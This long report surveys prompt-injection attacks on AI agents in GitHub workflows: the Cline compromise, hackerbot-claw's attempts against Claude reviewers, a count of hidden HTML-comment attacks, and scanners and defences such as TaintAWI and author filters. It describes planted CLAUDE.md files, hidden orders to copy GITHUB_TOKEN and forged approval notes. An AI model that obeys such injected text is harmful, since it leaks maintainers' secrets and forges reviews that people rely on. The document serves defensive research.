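Khan called the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. Cline's post-mortem says only that an attacker could have used this route. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the prompt injection. Snyk states outright that the actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. This cannot be literally true, because Cline had removed the workflow by then, so the thief must have taken the token earlier.

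Cline's package was certainly compromised, probably through agentic workflow injection. The injected issue appeared three days before the first suspicious failure, and none of these accounts gives another explanation. But neither Cline nor Khan has published proof that the same person opened the issue, poisoned the cache, wrote the email and published the package.

### An automated attacker meets two agents

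Ten days after the unauthorised release, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking public repositories. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Two of its targets used AI agents, which it tried to manipulate.

One target was the issue-triage agent in the main repository of Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. Datadog's own account, *When an AI agent came knocking* by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that the bot opened two issues there on 27 February. One contained instructions to put a label on every open issue, and the other contained instructions to edit the file that sets who must review changes. The text referred to defensive instructions in Datadog's prompt, so the attacker had evidently studied the workflow. Claude detected both attempts and continued sorting the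 issues. Datadog's staff confirmed this from the job's output and found that even a successful injection could not have reached any sensitive secrets.

The other target was the agent that reviewed pull requests for ambient-code/platform. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), an analysis for StepSecurity, describes this real case of config-file injection. The bot replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to alter the README, commit the change and post a false approval. The workflow used `pull_request_target`, checked out the fork's files and let any user trigger it, so the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, loaded the planted file as the project's own instructions. It refused to follow them and warned the maintainers not to merge. It also refused the instructions in a second pull request, which disguised them as review guidelines.

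Sharma credits a list of permitted commands as a further layer of protection, because it let Claude view and comment on pull requests but not write files. The list would have prevented the commit, but the project depended entirely on the model to prevent the false approval, since posting comments was the agent's job.

The bot had far more success with old workflow flaws that involved no agent than with prompt injection. It used a pwn request to steal a powerful token from Trivy, the security scanner, and the token was then used to make the repository private and delete years of releases. It also got into a smaller Datadog repository by script injection, but protections on the main branch limited it to a harmless commit.

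### A search for hidden instructions

These incidents became known because someone was already watching the repository. Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched more systematically in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*. Both work for Radware, and Nakibly is also at the Technion in Israel. They collected every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026, about 95 million. They added some 48 million older items and comments from GH Archive, which records public GitHub activity but now captures only a small part of it.

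The researchers looked for text hidden in HTML comments. After they removed routine markers left by automated tools, 4.9 million items still contained hidden text. A fast language model flagged 34,448 of these as possibly addressed to an AI, and a stronger model kept 13,141. More than half of those contained only text from the project's own template, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. They reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and accepted 2,281.

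Only 43 of the 2,281 were attacks. Two-thirds of the total came from projects giving instructions to their own agents, such as hidden notes that an agent uses to claim an issue so that others leave it alone. Another 374 steered what an agent wrote, often by choosing the language of its reviews, and 345 were restrictions on contributors' agents or requests that they identify themselves.

The notes that a project's own agents leave for each other also create a risk, because anyone who can comment can type the same note. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 notes recording an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. A forged note would work only if the agent or script reading it didn't check who wrote it. The researchers did not test this, and they found no attack that copied a real note.

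### How the researchers judged intent

An instruction to skip a check is routine when a project gives it to its own agent, but it is an attack when an outsider hides it in an issue. Nakibly and Babo therefore asked whether the text tried to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. Under this test, a project's owner can also be the attacker, as in one README where the lead developer had hidden an order for visitors' agents to buy a certain cryptocurrency token.

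The researchers excluded tests that owners ran on their own repositories, 11 outside probes that were clearly harmless, and 30 items that targeted scripts instead of agents, as the September campaign did. They counted text that claimed to be a test but asked an agent to run commands, since an attacker can make that claim too. Six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack worked. Researchers or bounty hunters therefore probably wrote some of the 43, although an agent that obeyed would still have leaked real data.

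Human review was essential because the models had labelled 1,019 of the reviewed items as attacks, and reviewers confirmed only 32 of those. They found the other 11 attacks among items that the models had put in a milder category. A second reviewer checked 243 items without seeing the first labels, but the paper doesn't report how often the two disagreed.

### Whom the attacks were aimed at

Nineteen of the attacks tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to make the agent do an unrelated task, and eight tried to forge the agent's verdict. One account was behind 11 of the 16 unrelated tasks. It posted bait issues in its own repositories that told any agent working on them to give the account stars and follow it. The 24 attacks most like agentic workflow injection addressed a particular agent run by the project, usually one that sorted issues.

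Two issues opened in OpenAI's Codex repository in April 2026 were attempts to steal the labeler's secrets, and one was disguised as an update to the labeler's instructions. In July, an issue in Google's Gemini CLI repository looked like an ordinary bug report but contained hidden instructions for the agent that finds duplicate issues. The agent was to use its shell tool to copy the `GITHUB_TOKEN` to a place where a later step might publish it. In a Microsoft repository, a fake note to the triage agent said that someone had already reviewed the issue and that the agent must let it through.

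Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories of six large technology companies, including these three. Nine attacks named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker could only have learned by reading the workflow. Of the 35 attacks from accounts that still existed, only two came from accounts less than a month old, so blocking new accounts would have stopped very few.

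On 10 November 2026, the hidden text of 34 attacks was still online. Only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but agents can still read the text of a closed issue.

### Would the attacks have worked?

Nakibly and Babo tested each of the 43 attacks on five models, giving each model a short prompt for the kind of agent under attack and mock tools that recorded requests without carrying them out. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, complied fully with seven attacks and partly with an eighth, or 19 percent of the total. It complied at least partly with four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. In one of the attempts to steal secrets, an attack on OpenAI's labeler, the model tried to contact the attacker's address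 and print environment variables.

When the researchers removed HTML comments from the text before passing it to the models, no model performed any of the injected actions. Removing comments would not stop instructions written in visible text.

A small model is a natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue, so Luna's result is relevant to real projects. But the researchers took only one response from each model to each attack, and used none of the projects' actual prompts or software. A real harness might have blocked some of the eight successes, and a longer run might have produced others. Resistance also had a drawback, as Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items. An attacker who can't steer such an agent might still be able to stop it from sorting an issue.

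### How much the small number proves

The search found 43 attacks among 142.7 million items, or about one in 3.3 million, but it had large gaps. It did not cover instructions in visible text or titles, commit messages, code, or files such as CLAUDE.md. The archive included few comments and had no pull-request descriptions after early October 2025. The researchers' list includes neither hackerbot-claw's two attempts on agents nor the January issue in Cline's repository, so the search missed all the attempts described earlier in this section. The first screening also relied on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that later followed the instructions in eight of the attacks. The researchers took precautions against injection, but an attack that got Luna to classify it as harmless would not have been counted.

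Successful attacks may be especially hard to detect. Whoever opened the Cline issue cleared it away within minutes. Cline's nightly runs showed traces of the attack because the poisoning had partly failed, and Khan noticed them because he had been checking those runs for weeks. The theft became public when someone used the stolen token to publish a package. A thief who only used a stolen API key would have left much less evidence, and an AI reviewer induced not to report a flaw might leave none.

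Real attacks may nevertheless be rare, because attackers have easier options. The wfx-loot campaign relied on stolen tokens, and hackerbot-claw succeeded only through ordinary workflow flaws. The monthly number of hidden attacks also did not clearly grow between June and September 2026, although the numbers are too small to rule out a trend.

Nobody can calculate a success rate from this evidence, because the counts of attempts and successes are both incomplete. Nakibly and Babo measured what people had posted but did not examine what the projects' own agents did with it. The runs that those issues triggered would be the best evidence, and the projects that own them are in the best position to check.

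## Finding vulnerable workflows by static analysis

Reading workflow files reveals where an attack could succeed, even if nobody has tried one, whereas searching for posted attacks reveals only past attempts. Anyone can read the workflow files in a public repository to see which text goes into a prompt, who is allowed to start the agent and where the model's answer goes next. TaintAWI, a scanner built by Wang and colleagues, searches such files in bulk for agentic workflow injection. It is a static analyser, meaning it examines a program's text without running it.

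### Sources, sinks and the checks between them

TaintAWI uses taint analysis, which checks whether untrusted data can reach an operation where it could do harm. The analysis needs lists of sources, sinks and sanitisers. Sources are where untrusted data enters, such as an issue title. Sinks are operations that are dangerous when an attacker controls their input, such as a shell command. Sanitisers are checks or changes that make the data harmless or keep the attacker out.

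The analyser marks every value from a source as tainted. Anything the program copies or computes from a tainted value becomes tainted too. If a tainted value reaches a sink without passing through a sanitiser, the analyser reports the path. For example, it reports a step that pastes an issue's title (the source) directly into an `echo` command (the sink).

A static analyser often can't determine what a program would do, so its designers must decide which way it should err. It can over-approximate by assuming that taint spreads wherever this can't be ruled out, which raises false alarms, or it can assume that taint doesn't spread in those cases and miss real paths.

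TaintAWI treats the parts of the event context that outsiders can write as sources. In a Prompt-to-Agent (P2A) path, the sink is the prompt of an agent with tools. In a Prompt-to-Script (P2S) path, the sink is a later command that uses the model's answer, for example to edit an issue or push code. The sanitisers are guards that keep outsiders from starting the run.

### What 1,033 actions expose

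A workflow file doesn't show which of an action's inputs go to the model. To analyse a workflow that uses Codex Action, for example, one has to know that the action sends its `prompt` input to Codex and returns the answer as `final-message`. Wang and colleagues therefore surveyed actions before scanning any workflows. They collected most of them from the AI-assisted category of GitHub's marketplace, and 1,033 had metadata they could analyse.

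A language model read each action's metadata, documentation and source files and filled in a fixed form. The form recorded whether the action ran an agent, which inputs became part of a prompt, which outputs carried the agent's answer, and which settings limited who could call it. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 forms and agreed with 95.9 percent of the entries. They also reviewed the forms for the most widely used actions in full by hand. This review matters more than the sample because an error in one of those forms would affect hundreds of workflows.

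Of the 1,033 actions, 160 ran an agent, 453 had an input that went into a prompt, and 371 had an output that later steps could use. Only 21 had a setting that controlled who could call them. The researchers kept 292 actions as possible parts of an attack path, including 113 agents with a prompt input and 179 simpler actions with both a prompt input and an output.

The typical workflow is better protected than the figure of 21 suggests, because people don't choose actions at random. Ten actions appeared in at least 100 workflows each, with 7,258 references in total. Of the ten, only Claude Code Action and Codex Action had caller controls, but they made up almost four-fifths of the references. A maintainer can still switch the control off, as OpenAI did in its own labeler.

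### From YAML to a graph

TaintAWI first turns each YAML file into a structured record with three levels. The workflow level holds the triggers and permissions, the job level holds each job's dependencies and declared outputs, and the step level holds the actions, scripts and conditions. This puts the same information in the same place however the author wrote the file.

TaintAWI builds a graph from the record. Each node is either a value, such as an issue's title or an environment variable, or a place where something runs. A control-flow edge connects two nodes when one can run after the other, and a data-flow edge connects them when a value can pass from one to the other.

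Drawing the data-flow edges takes the most work, because a value can change its name several times, as the list of labels does in OpenAI's labeler. TaintAWI connects these names across steps, jobs and reusable workflows. It also follows simple assignments and file writes inside shell scripts, and passes embedded JavaScript to a separate analyser. It can fail to trace values through complicated shell code or scripts that call other files.

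Of the 496 paths that the researchers later confirmed, about half had more than five nodes and 49 had more than ten. A reviewer who looked only at the step that calls the model would miss most of a path this long.

### Five rules, one of them unusual

TaintAWI then applies five rules to the graph. Let *A* stand for one call to an AI action, with inputs Prompt(*A*) and outputs Output(*A*).

1. Every value in the list of sources is tainted.
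2. If *u* is tainted and a data-flow path leads from *u* to *v*, then *v* is tainted.
3. If a tainted value is in Prompt(*A*) and *A* is an agent, report P2A.
4. If a tainted value is in Prompt(*A*), then everything in Output(*A*) is tainted.
5. If a tainted value in Output(*A*) has a data-flow path to a sensitive later command, report P2S.

Only the fourth rule differs much from ordinary taint analysis. In ordinary code, an analyser can trace how a result depends on its inputs because the code copies or combines them. It can't trace that dependence through a language model. Comparing the model's input with its output may not reveal the influence either, because an issue could lead the model to answer "urgent" without containing that word.

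The analyser must therefore assume either that taint stops at the model or that it always passes through, and both assumptions are crude. Under the first, it can never find a P2S path. Under the second, it finds those paths along with some harmless ones. Wang and colleagues chose the second, which is sensible for a security tool because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but can't examine a path the tool never reported. When they removed this assumption, the number of confirmed P2S cases that TaintAWI found fell from 419 to zero.

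The rule doesn't account for how much influence an attacker could have. It treats a yes-or-no answer from a model as just as tainted as a page of free text. The researchers recommend that workflows check a model's answer against a strict list before using it, but their list of sanitisers contains only checks on who can start the run. TaintAWI might therefore still flag a workflow that follows this advice, and someone would have to dismiss the finding by hand.

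The third rule can instead cause TaintAWI to miss vulnerabilities. The survey classified GitHub's AI Inference action as a plain text generator, so TaintAWI cannot report P2A for it, even though a maintainer can connect that action to a set of GitHub tools.

### Which tainted workflows had a guard

After applying the rules, TaintAWI checks the triggers, the conditions on jobs and steps, and the action's own caller settings to determine whether an outsider could start the run. Of 881 workflows with a tainted path, it classified 362 (41.1 percent) as having an effective guard.

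In 306 of the 362 guarded cases, the only guard was a control built into the action by the company that supplies it. Another 27 relied only on a condition in the workflow file, and 29 had both. Workflow authors had added an effective check of their own in just 56 of the 881 cases.

Without this step, TaintAWI would have reported 881 workflows instead of 519, and only 56 percent of the reports would have been correct by the researchers' standard.

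A check that a scanner accepts may still fail. The Hacker News describes how someone who could edit issues but not start Claude could change a trusted user's issue after it triggered the workflow but before Claude read it. GitHub corrected a similar problem in its own scanner, CodeQL. Some workflows check a field such as the name of the pull request's author, which is empty when the triggering event doesn't involve a pull request. Since September, CodeQL has counted such a check as protection only for events that fill in the field, and GitHub (2026) warned users that more alerts might follow.

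### What the scan found

Wang and colleagues ran TaintAWI on the 13,392 workflows they had collected. The analysis took just over 12 minutes and used little more than one processor core on average, so a project could run it on every change to a workflow.

TaintAWI flagged 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed them all by hand and judged 496 exploitable, a precision of 95.6 percent. Other people had already publicly reported 153 of these problems, which remained unfixed, and the other 343 were new.

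The text came from an issue's title or body in 86.5 percent of the cases. P2S paths appeared in 419 cases (84.5 percent) and P2A paths in 103 (20.8 percent), and 26 workflows contained both. AI Inference accounted for 393 cases (79.2 percent). The number of cases per workflow using an action differs greatly between actions.

| Action | Workflows scanned | Judged exploitable | Share | Built-in caller control |
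|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| Gemini CLI action | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| Claude Code Base Action | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
| Codex Action | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

Since AI Inference can't produce a P2A finding under the third rule, all 393 of its cases must be P2S only. The other actions account for 103 cases, the same as the number of P2A findings. About four-fifths of the vulnerable workflows therefore contain a model that only writes text, followed by a script that uses the text without checking it. Copies of GitHub's old summary template made up 93 of the 519 reports. The scan is strong evidence of a common mistake in using AI Inference, but it found far fewer cases of agents that an outsider can steer directly.

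The share for Claude Code Action is low partly because the action doesn't run for strangers by default. But TaintAWI would also miss many workflows in which strangers can start Claude. When Claude looks up an issue with its own tools, as in the attacks Daelman reported, no expression in the YAML carries the issue's text into the prompt, so TaintAWI has no source to trace.

### How much "exploitable" covers

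Wang and colleagues read each workflow's files to judge whether it was exploitable. They did not attack the 496 workflows, which would have been unethical without the owners' permission, and they did not consider how often each workflow's model would follow an injected instruction. They could therefore have counted a workflow as exploitable even if its model resisted every attack that Nakibly and Babo collected.

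The privileged operation may also be minor. The possible effects included writing to GitHub (which covers adding labels and posting comments) in 391 cases, running shell commands or other tools in 307, and writing files in 81. These categories overlap, but the figures imply that 189 workflows gave an attacker no way to run shell commands or other tools. In many of those, they could presumably do little more than put a wrong label or a misleading comment on an issue.

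*We cannot simulate AI security research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more sceptical of this whole class of vulnerability. It argues that the newest models are increasingly hard to deceive, and that a deceived agent usually holds a GitHub token too limited for a serious attack on a software supply chain. It also notes that Aikido named four vulnerable tools in its PromptPwnd report but demonstrated an attack on only one.

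The objection about evidence is fair, and it applies more strongly to 496 workflows that nobody has attacked. The argument about tokens is weaker, because the token in Cline's triage job couldn't change code either, but the job shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's software. TaintAWI analyzes one chain of data at a time and excludes cache poisoning, so it would have reported the open triage agent without showing how far an attacker could get from there.

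A static scan also can't show whether a workflow works. Its secrets may be missing, or every run may fail. When the researchers chose which of the 343 new cases to report, they prioritized repositories with at least one GitHub star or one successful workflow run. Only 187 cases qualified, which implies that the other 156 were in repositories with neither. Those workflows may have the flaw, but many of them probably have no users who could be harmed.

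### Four other scanners

Wang and colleagues ran four other tools on the same workflows. Prompt Injection Scanner uses keywords to find steps that involve AI and checks whether untrusted expressions reach them. Aikido's rules for Opengrep, a pattern-matching tool, look mainly for untrusted expressions written directly into a prompt. Argus and CodeQL are taint analysers for GitHub workflows in general, and the researchers specified for both which action inputs were prompts.

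| Scanner | Workflows flagged | Found among the 496 confirmed cases | P2S cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 0 |
| Opengrep with Aikido's rules | 1,658 | 73 | 0 |
| Argus | 831 | 66 | 0 |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 | 0 |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 | 419 |

TaintAWI's perfect score in the third column is uninformative because the 496 cases are the ones it reported itself. The comparison excludes any vulnerable workflow it missed. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of vulnerable workflows, and they call the measure coverage of confirmed cases instead of recall, the share of all real cases that a tool finds.

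The gap between the tools also comes largely from the rule that a model's output counts as tainted. The evaluation did not add this rule to Argus or CodeQL, because that would have given them TaintAWI's main idea. This is a reasonable way to show that existing tools lack the idea, but it guarantees that they find no P2S cases. The comparison is more even on the 103 P2A cases, of which Prompt Injection Scanner found 78. TaintAWI's lead there is modest, and even this set consists only of cases that TaintAWI found.

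TaintAWI's clear advantage is that it gives maintainers fewer alerts to read. The researchers manually reviewed 400 alerts that TaintAWI had not raised, 100 from each of the other four tools. They found 13 workflows that TaintAWI should have reported. By their criteria, about 97 percent of the 400 alerts were not agentic workflow injection.

The 13 misses still matter because the four tools raised roughly 5,700 alerts that TaintAWI did not. If 3.25 percent of those alerts were real, TaintAWI would have missed around 185 workflows, or fewer if several tools flagged the same ones. This estimate is rough because the paper doesn't give the misses for each tool, but it suggests that 496 may be well short of the true number, even for kinds of path that other scanners can recognise. The researchers traced the misses to incomplete lists of prompts and outputs, unfamiliar commands, and scripts that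 the analysis couldn't follow.

### Paths that nobody's rule describes

The sample of 400 was drawn only from workflows that at least one of the other tools had flagged, so it provides little evidence about attacks that none of the tools has a rule for. The clearest example is config-file injection, which Isbarov and colleagues consider the central weakness in the systems they tested. The planted file arrives with the checked-out code, so TaintAWI could correctly find no tainted prompt in a workflow that is vulnerable to the attack.

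Google's published example for labelling several issues at once may show another gap. It fetches issues by running a GitHub command, so their text doesn't come from the event that started the run. More than 100 workflows had adopted the example or a close variant, but only 31 of the confirmed cases use Google's action. The researchers don't explain the difference, but it could arise if the analysis tracked only text from event fields.

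The scan is also limited because Wang and colleagues collected only workflow files that call a known action. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) instead started with about 197,000 active repositories, chosen without regard to AI, and searched the history of every workflow file for signs of an agent.

The share of newly agentic workflows that used an agent vendor's own action fell from 73.9 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. In the later quarter, another 27.6 percent started the agent from the command line, and 26.6 percent used GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for writing workflows in plain text. A search like the one used to build TaintAWI's collection would now miss more than half of the new workflows.

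Agentic workflows are harder to detect when they don't use a vendor's action. Ogenrwot and colleagues checked 576 of their own detections and confirmed 96.1 percent of the matches on a vendor's action but only 81.9 percent of those on shell commands, some of which installed an agent without running it. They confirmed 51 percent of the matches on actions in the marketplace's AI category that they couldn't link to a known agent. They also estimate that 44 percent of repositories lose their agentic workflows within a year of adopting one, so any count of vulnerable files soon goes out of date.

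Ogenrwot and colleagues found guards more often than TaintAWI did. In their data, 85 percent of agentic workflows triggered by issues or comments restricted who could start them, as did 55 percent of the 327 agentic workflows that used the riskier `pull_request_target`. The two studies count different workflows, so their figures don't conflict. TaintAWI's 41 percent applies only to workflows where it had already traced an outsider's text to a prompt, and its collection included many small projects that use AI Inference. Ogenrwot and colleagues included only projects with at least 300 commits, and they warn that their restriction labels are exploratory and not a security assessment.

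### What happened after the reports

Of the 187 cases that Wang and colleagues prioritised, 102 were in repositories with no private channel for reporting security problems. The researchers withheld the details of those cases and asked the maintainers to set up a channel. They formally reported the other 85. By the time they wrote the paper, they had received 26 replies, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases.

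All 26 replies at least acknowledged the problem, which supports the researchers' judgement, but maintainers who disagreed may have ignored the message. Two of the flaws, in the medical-imaging project nnUNet and the model-training tool XTuner, had received CVE numbers, and seven more were waiting for one.

The paper's list of replies shows accepted and fixed cases in 21 repositories with about 57,000 stars in total, fewer than the paper's totals of 23 repositories and more than 130,000 stars. The higher figures include OpenAI's Codex repository, with 75,373 stars, and the repository of Google's Gemini action, both of which the list records only as "acknowledged". The paper reports elsewhere that Google did correct its example, but counting that repository would add fewer than 2,000 stars. The fixes reached a few well-known projects, including a security-testing guide from OWASP, but 11 of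 the 24 cases were in repositories with fewer than ten stars.

### Newer scanners and a larger count

Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Comment and Control*, report 4,174 GitHub workflows that an outsider could hijack, more than eight times TaintAWI's total. Two of them, Zhengyu Liu and Aonan Guan, had also worked on the credential thefts of the same name. Their tool, JAW, combines static analysis with running the workflow:

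1. It collects all the conditions between the trigger and the agent, including those inside the action's own code, and uses a solver to work out whether an outsider could satisfy them together.
2. It runs the workflow with marked text in the fields that an outsider controls, and records where the marks appear in the request to the model and what warnings surround them.
3. It tests which tools the agent can really use and what restrictions apply.
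4. It uses this information to generate and refine attacks for that particular workflow.

JAW's first three stages address weaknesses in TaintAWI. TaintAWI checks for familiar kinds of guard but doesn't solve the conditions, and it relies on its survey to determine what an action does with a prompt. JAW follows the text into the action and can detect whether the action shortens it, filters it or labels it as untrusted. The last stage covers the model's behaviour, which TaintAWI leaves out.

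The two totals still can't be compared directly. Fendley and colleagues include attacks in which a maintainer starts the agent on text that a stranger wrote, whereas TaintAWI treats a workflow as sufficiently protected if strangers can't start the run. That difference could add many workflows that use Claude Code Action with its default settings to Fendley and colleagues' total. Running a workflow in a laboratory is also closer to an attack than reading its YAML, but outside researchers don't have the project's secrets or know all its settings. Both papers appeared in May 2026, and no independent team seems to have checked either list since.

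Maintainers can use several simpler tools. sisaku-security's *AI Action Prompt Injection Rule* describes a check that recognises known AI actions and looks for untrusted expressions in four prompt settings. It ignores values that an outsider can't choose, such as the issue number. But it examines only the setting itself, so it would miss untrusted text that arrives through an environment variable. The Agentic Actions Auditor, from the security company Trail of Bits, covers environment variables as well as sandbox settings, tool permissions and user lists. It is a set of instructions for an AI assistant, so its results depend on the assistant that follows them. *gh-prompt-scan* can fail a build when it finds a dangerous pattern, but its documentation warns that a clean report does not prove a workflow safe.

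Conventional workflow scanners mostly look for problems other than agentic workflow injection. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) compares several of them. In actionlint, 28 of 36 rules check whether GitHub can run the file properly, while zizmor covers all ten common security weaknesses in the comparison. Maintainers still need such a tool because most successful attacks on workflows have used older flaws. However, one can learn little from a passing result about what an agent might do.

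CodeQL could reach far more projects than any of the specialised tools because GitHub offers it in its own code scanning. In July, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0* (2026) added a query for untrusted text that reaches a model's system prompt, but only for JavaScript and TypeScript programs. It added no comparable query for GitHub Actions. GitHub (2026) reports that the August version adjusted the cache-poisoning queries to its new limits on who can write to a cache, so the company does keep its workflow rules up to date.

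Researchers could eventually use run logs to measure how often an open path leads to harm. *GH-AWTrace* (2026) links 25,014 workflows written for GitHub Agentic Workflows to more than 4.1 million run records and 562,877 log archives, which researchers could use to compare what a workflow permits with what its agent did. But the collection doesn't cover the actions in TaintAWI's scan. GitHub also keeps logs only for a limited time, so for many of the 496 workflows, the logs from before the researchers found them may already be gone.

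## Restricting who can start the agent and what it can use

If a stranger's text can reach an agent, a maintainer can often reduce the risk by changing a few lines of YAML. Some changes restrict who can start the agent, and others remove credentials, tools or files that it doesn't need. *GitInject* (Isbarov et al.) tested several of these measures on live workflows to find out which attacks each one stopped and which ordinary tasks it broke.

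### Nine attacks and five ordinary tasks

The researchers tested the measures against nine of their eleven attacks. They left out the two that arrive through issues because the measures apply only to pull requests. Six of the nine relied on a planted instruction file, two put instructions in a pull request's description, and one was denial of wallet. The researchers ran each attack on a workflow and model where it had already worked, so the nine successes without a defence are a baseline, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed.

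They used five ordinary review tasks to measure how much each defence impaired the agent's work, including finding a vulnerability, noticing missing tests and noticing outdated documentation. They ran every attack and task five times under each defence.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that still worked | Which attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All |
| `persist-credentials: false` | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four judgment manipulations, theft of the Gemini API key, denial of wallet |
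| Fewer tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four judgment manipulations, denial of wallet |
| No Markdown files in the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Both attacks in a pull request's description, denial of wallet |
| Author filter | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |
| Advisory-only permissions | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All, though the agent can no longer merge |
| Cheap stack: `persist-credentials: false`, fewer tools, no Markdown files | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | Judgment manipulation in a description, denial of wallet |
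| Cheap stack and author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |

Isbarov and colleagues recommend a combination of defenses that includes removing tools and removing Markdown files for projects that want fully automatic reviews of outside contributions. Each of these two measures alone made the agent fail one more task. The combination also made it fail only one more, so both measures probably broke the same task.

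### Who may start the agent

An author filter checks the account behind a pull request and runs the agent only if that account belongs to the project. It stopped all nine attacks because they came from outside accounts. It would not protect against a malicious instruction file that a maintainer had already merged.

Two of the main agentic actions have a similar built-in filter, but it checks who started the run, not who wrote the text. According to Anthropic, Claude Code Action requires whoever triggers a run from an issue or pull request to have write access to the repository. It also rejects bots that the maintainer hasn't listed, which keeps them from triggering Claude in a loop. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* describes the same write-access rule, and OpenAI's list of settings shows that Codex Action also blocks bots by default. Wang and colleagues found no such control in Google's action,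 so a maintainer has to write one into the workflow.

| Action | Who can start it by default | What the agent can use by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Users with write access | With a plain-text prompt, no shell or GitHub API until the maintainer grants them |
| Codex Action | Users with write access | Broad access to the runner, without administrator rights |
| Gemini CLI action | Anyone who can trigger the workflow | Settings files only from folders that the maintainer has marked as trusted |

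The Gemini entry applies to version 0.1.22 and later of Google's action, because The Hacker News (2026) lists all earlier versions as affected by the trust flaw that Google fixed in April.

Maintainers can undo these defaults with a single setting. Anthropic's *Security* guide warns that Claude Code Action doesn't check the permissions of bots on its allowed list. If a public project uses an asterisk to allow all bots, anyone can create a GitHub App and use it to start Claude with their own prompt. OpenAI's *Security* explains that Codex Action's list of trusted bots doesn't accept an asterisk. Claude Code Base Action, the simpler component underneath Claude Code Action, doesn't check who triggered the run or restore the project's configuration files from the base branch.

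A workflow can itself check GitHub's author association, a field that describes an account's relationship to the repository. The *Claude Code Review* workflow of OpenWrt, a project that develops software for routers, accepts only owners, members and collaborators. A comment in the file describes them as users with write access, but an organisation's members don't all have write access to each of its repositories. Claude Code Action's own check should reject members without write access, but a workflow that starts an agent from the command line would have only the association check.

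### Does an author filter defeat the purpose?

An open-source project may install an AI reviewer because it receives more outside contributions than its maintainers can read. An author filter restricts the reviewer to contributions from people the maintainers already trust, which excludes the outside contributions it was installed to handle. The loss is even greater for issue triage, since most of the issues that need sorting come from strangers.

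*GitInject* probably understates how often an author filter blocks legitimate work. The filter rejects pull requests based only on who sent them, so if just one of the five ordinary tasks failed, the other four presumably came from accounts the filter admits. In a project where every contribution comes from outside, the filter would stop the agent from running on any of them.

The objection is sound, but it also applies to the standard products. In public projects, Anthropic's example of automatic review runs only on branches in the same repository, because GitHub withholds the API key from forks. Maintainers who want automatic reviews of outside contributors' pull requests therefore have to loosen a restriction first.

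OpenWrt's workflow is a reasonable compromise for pull requests. It starts Claude when someone from the project writes `/claude` in a comment, and it checks who wrote the comment rather than who opened the pull request. An outside contributor can therefore still get a review if a maintainer posts that comment. Letting anyone who has had a change merged start the agent would also loosen the restriction, but an attacker could qualify by getting a typo fix merged.

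### What a maintainer approves

GitHub can require a maintainer to approve workflows started by outside pull requests before the agent runs. If the maintainer refuses, the attacker can't steal a key, influence a review or use up the budget. If the maintainer agrees, the agent has the same tools and reads the same text as it would without the approval step. Isbarov and colleagues therefore treat approval as a different way of running the service and don't give it a success rate.

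Approval can also cover text that nobody has seen. *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* (Jha) describes a flaw that someone with GitHub's triage role could exploit without being able to start Claude. That person waited for a maintainer to authorise a run, then moved the run's cutoff to include material added after the authorisation. A maintainer can reduce this risk by giving the agent the saved text of the event instead of letting it fetch the current version.

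GitHub added another kind of approval on 28 July 2026. It now automatically holds a run in a public repository if it identifies the workflow as potentially malicious, and the run starts only after a collaborator with write access approves it (GitHub, 2026). Maintainers don't have to configure the hold. The collaborator must approve from a logged-in web session, so someone who has only a stolen access token should not be able to release the run.

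The hold does little against agentic workflow injection. GitHub designed it to stop attackers who use stolen credentials to push their own malicious workflows. An injected issue instead uses the trigger the maintainers chose to start a workflow they wrote. The hold also doesn't apply to private repositories, as the Gheist campaign showed, or to GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies host themselves.

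Administrators can set stricter rules with a policy that GitHub (2026) released in preview in June. The policy lists who may trigger workflows and which events may start them. GitHub checks it before each run, so an intruder who edits a workflow file can't get around it. Blocking issue events for outsiders would also prevent them from triggering a triage agent that is open to everyone, but it would stop any conventional workflow that posts a welcome message to new users or checks the format of their reports.

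### Fewer credentials

Setting `persist-credentials: false` stops `actions/checkout` from leaving the `GITHUB_TOKEN` on the runner's disk. It was the only measure in *GitInject* that blocked attacks without breaking a task, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses `actions/checkout`, with or without an agent. A workflow that pushes commits in a later step will need to authenticate another way.

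The setting doesn't protect the model provider's key, and it may not remove every copy of the token. Google's published workflow uses it, but a planted GEMINI.md led the agent to a `GITHUB_TOKEN` in one of the runner's temporary folders. Isbarov and colleagues don't explain how that copy got there.

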